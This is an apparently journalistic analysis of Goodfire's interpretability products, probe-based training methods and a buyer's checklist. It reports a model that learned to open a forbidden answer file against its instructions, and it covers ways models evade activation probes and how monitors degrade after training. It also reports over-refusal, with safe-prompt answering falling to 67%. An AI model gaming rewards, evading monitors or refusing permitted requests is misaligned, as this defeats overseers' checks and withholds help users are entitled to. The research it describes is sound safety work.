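Goodfire's current product is Silico, a research agent that runs experiments on models. It costs $1,000 a month, with a half-price offer for the first two months at launch. The fee covers roughly five to ten automated experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each at full price. Balsam said Goodfire wasn't making significant money on individual subscriptions. The company also sells seven-figure contracts to large customers.

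Silico's main claim is about research productivity, and it could hold even if features aren't canonical. Named users include Baseten, which is studying how to make models run more efficiently, and Prime Intellect, which is automating post-training. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the study of consciousness reports discussed in the first section, has used Silico to test whether models notice concepts that researchers insert into their activations. Balsam described other successes, including one in which a user edited a model's weights to rescue a failed training run. These examples show the range of things people try with Silico, but not how often it succeeds or whether another tool would have done as well.

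A fair test is easy to design, because Silico runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A buyer could give the same underlying model free interpretability software and the same computing budget, give both systems ten problems with known answers, and have someone grade the reports without knowing which system wrote each one. The difference in grades would measure what Goodfire's infrastructure and instructions add.

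Automated experiments also produce false discoveries. An agent that runs ten experiments a week runs about 43 a month. If every idea it tested were wrong and it accepted results at the usual 5% significance level, it would still report about two discoveries a month. A buyer should ask to see the failed experiments as well as the successful ones.

### Using probes as training rewards

Goodfire's newer training methods mostly use probes or similar directions, without a catalogue of named features. A known danger of training against a probe is that the model can lower its penalty by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour, instead of by behaving better. In the hallucination work, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The trained model then can't evade detection by changing its activations,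 although it still might by changing its text.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published a broader set of tests in November. For reward hacking, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target number. The model could read a file containing the target, although its instructions told it not to. During training, they changed the reward $r$ for each attempt to

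$$r' = r - \lambda s, \qquad s = \frac{M - \bar{M}}{\sigma}$$

Here $M$ is the probe's highest reading during the attempt, and $\bar{M}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these highest readings over a group of 32 attempts. The penalty strength $\lambda$ was at most 0.4. At that strength, the reward for a successful attempt falls from 1 to 0.2 if its reading is two standard deviations above the mean, and rises to 1.2 if its reading is half a standard deviation below. Training therefore pushes the model toward successful attempts with lower probe readings.

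With ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them within ten updates. Every version of the probe penalty suppressed this, and the model ended up solving 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. A penalty based on a random direction didn't suppress it. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, which the model hadn't trained on. After ordinary training on arithmetic, it opened a forbidden answer file in 99% of chess puzzles, compared with at most 0.4% after training with the penalty.

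This result, averaged over three training runs, is strong for a 9-billion-parameter model. But the puzzles had an easy permitted solution. The prompt gave a range containing the target, which was always the lowest number in that range. A model that learned this pattern could earn full reward without opening the file, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the permitted solution is hard.

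The baselines also left out an obvious alternative, a fixed penalty for opening the file. A simple rule could apply it because opening the file leaves a record. Fel and colleagues tried discarding the attempts that opened the file, which worked in only one of three runs, but this removes the bad examples without punishing them. A probe should be most useful for cheating that no simple rule can detect. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, an outside test on simple arithmetic, found that the cheating that emerged was usually low-effort and obvious, and that subtler kinds almost never appeared during training.

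Another outside experiment had much worse results. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on similar puzzles. Their probe identified correct answers almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added it to the reward, so an accurate probe does not guarantee a good training signal. They repeated the study on a model three times as large. They used their probe to reward signs of a correct answer, while Goodfire used its probe to penalise signs of a forbidden action and left the reward for correct answers in place.

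### Side effects of the new method

Goodfire also tried to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, less willing to give harmful answers. The frozen-copy version cut their harmfulness scores on one test from about 0.70 to 0.01. But the share of safe prompts that Mistral, the smaller model, answered fell from 98% to 80%, the lowest rate the researchers allowed when choosing which version of the model to report. On safe prompts not used for that choice, the share fell from 91% to 67%.

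Fel and colleagues describe this drawback as "a few more refusals". For a company with a customer-service chatbot, refusing a third of such prompts could matter more than the reduction in harm. With longer training, the answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals that still received low harmfulness scores. These results come from one training run per setting.

Training can also make the probe a worse monitor. When the researchers trained the puzzle-solving model directly through the probe, the probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. In the other versions, it stayed at 87% to 90%. A newly fitted probe reached at least 97% in every case, so the information was still in the activations. A customer who kept using the old probe after retraining might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

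Some safety researchers call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique" for this reason, and have criticised Goodfire for investing in it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research because it could plausibly help safety, but leaves open whether frontier developers should use the method. This distinction seems sensible, since a paper that measures how a monitor fails is useful even if the method never reaches a product.

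The sycophancy experiments covered the largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction while it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The penalty kept sycophancy from rising and preserved the benefits of the training. When a language model labelled the text that most activated the direction, most of its labels described formatting or the boundaries of passages. A search of those labels for "sycophancy" would probably have missed this effective direction.

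Outside reaction has been cautiously hopeful. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough", but that its practical use would depend partly on how much human effort it takes to identify and interpret a model's internal patterns. Booth estimates that the models are about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help, but nobody has published a test at frontier size.

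### Claims that outsiders can check without the model

Scientific findings are easier to judge than claims about a model's thoughts, because researchers can test them in the world. In January 2026, Goodfire published work on the company Prima Mente's epigenetic model, which learns from chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work. Goodfire says that by studying the model, it found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in the body) for detecting Alzheimer's.

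This claim can be true even if features are not canonical. Another dictionary might lack the pattern that led the researchers to the marker, but that wouldn't change how well the marker distinguishes patients from healthy people. To test the claim, researchers would define the measurement exactly, take it in new patients from other hospitals, and compare its accuracy with that of existing tests and an ordinary statistical analysis of the same data. The funding announcement omits the number of patients and the marker's accuracy, so it doesn't provide enough evidence for a medical or investment decision.

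Goodfire also calls the same work the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Even if the biomarker were perfect, someone would still have to show that the finding is major, that nobody did something similar earlier, and that getting it required studying the model's internals.

Rediscoveries are a useful intermediate test. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, recovered the tree of life from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists already know much about how species are related, so they can check the result. A match shows that the method can find real structure, but not how often an unfamiliar pattern is real.

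The November paper includes a medical example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapse. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 latents, had a language model pick out the ones that seemed to mark tubes or other misleading clues, and used those latents to reduce the X-ray model's reliance on the clues.

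Ordinary training on the misleading data gave 33.3% accuracy in the group of patients where the model did worst. Training the same classifier on balanced data gave 56.0%, and several versions of Goodfire's method matched or exceeded that without using drain labels to find the clues. The method used the features only to identify what to correct. The correction was then tested by measuring accuracy on patients whose drain status was known, so mislabelled or missing latents would have led to a poor score.

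### The claims compared

The table includes one claim from Anthropic, whose study of 29 features is a good example of a developer testing its own wording.

| Claim | Needs canonical features? | Who tested it | Baseline | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024: steering is a "precise, surgical change" | Yes, if it means that only one concept changes | Anthropic, on 29 features | The same features at other strengths, and prompts in a preliminary test | Whether a different dictionary would reduce the side effects |
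| Deng, August 2024: "precise controls" | Yes, as a general claim | Sprejer and colleagues, for Auto Steer | A prompt and the unsteered model | Lower steering strengths at equal levels of the behaviour |
| Goodfire, December 2024: jailbreak resistance at no cost | No | Goodfire | The model without the edit | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Goodfire, April 2025: access to "internal thoughts" | Yes | Sheshadri and colleagues tested the dictionary as an audit tool | Chat alone and other tools | Whether audit results survive a second dictionary |
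| Goodfire, February 2026: hallucinations cut by half | No | Goodfire | Not stated in the announcement | Replication by an outside group |
| Goodfire, February 2026: new Alzheimer's biomarkers | No | Goodfire | Not stated in the announcement | Independent groups of patients |
| The Cognitive Revolution, 2026: Silico beats general coding agents at interpretability research | No | Goodfire and its users, informally | None given | A blind comparison on the same tasks |
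| Fel and colleagues, November 2026: cheating falls to almost zero | No | Goodfire | Ordinary training, a random direction and filtering | Frontier-size models, and tasks with no easy honest solution |

Goodfire's newer claims mostly assume less than its older ones, and the November paper reports several of its own failures. That makes the newer claims easier to test, but Goodfire has still done most of the testing itself.

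In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce work with its internal models and systems. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's team will monitor training and investigate unexpected behaviour, and that most results will go to OpenAI's own researchers, with some made public later. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. These talks show that a well-informed customer values Goodfire's people and ideas, but they are weak evidence for any one product, since OpenAI could want the team without wanting Silico.

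### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can ask these questions of any company that sells control over a model's concepts, and regulators can ask for written answers to them.

1. What exactly does the tool detect or change? An adequate answer is a written definition with its main subtypes and borderline cases, along with labelled examples. A feature's name is not enough.
2. How does it compare with a prompt, a linear probe and a simple rule? The vendor should have tested all that apply on the same data. For steering, it should have adjusted each method until the target behaviour was equally common, and then compared the side effects.
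3. How often does it miss cases, and how often does it raise false alarms? The vendor should give both rates at the threshold the customer will use, measured on the customer's own traffic. It should also plant known cases and report how many the tool found, because "no feature fired" means little without that number.
4. What else changed? The vendor should have chosen the measures before the test and included refusals of harmless requests. It should also give margins of error. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points either way, so "no loss" means no loss larger than that.
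5. Would another dictionary give the same result? An adequate answer is a repeat with a different width and seed, or, for a probe, with different training examples. A vendor that hasn't done this can still make a claim about one latent or probe, but should drop phrases such as "the model's concepts".
6. How large was the largest model you tested, and how similar was it to ours? The vendor should give results for the customer's model, or offer a trial before the customer pays for a full deployment.
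7. Who has tested this outside your company? The vendor should name someone who had full access, was free to publish bad results, and disclosed any financial ties. Even news coverage can have such ties. Booth's article in TIME discloses that the magazine's owner runs Salesforce, which invested in Goodfire.
8. What happens when the model changes? The vendor should retest the original monitor after every update, compare it with a newly fitted one, and tell the customer when the two disagree.
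9. What can we keep if you close the service? An adequate contract gives the customer the weights, labels, version numbers, thresholds and test examples in a form that works without the vendor.
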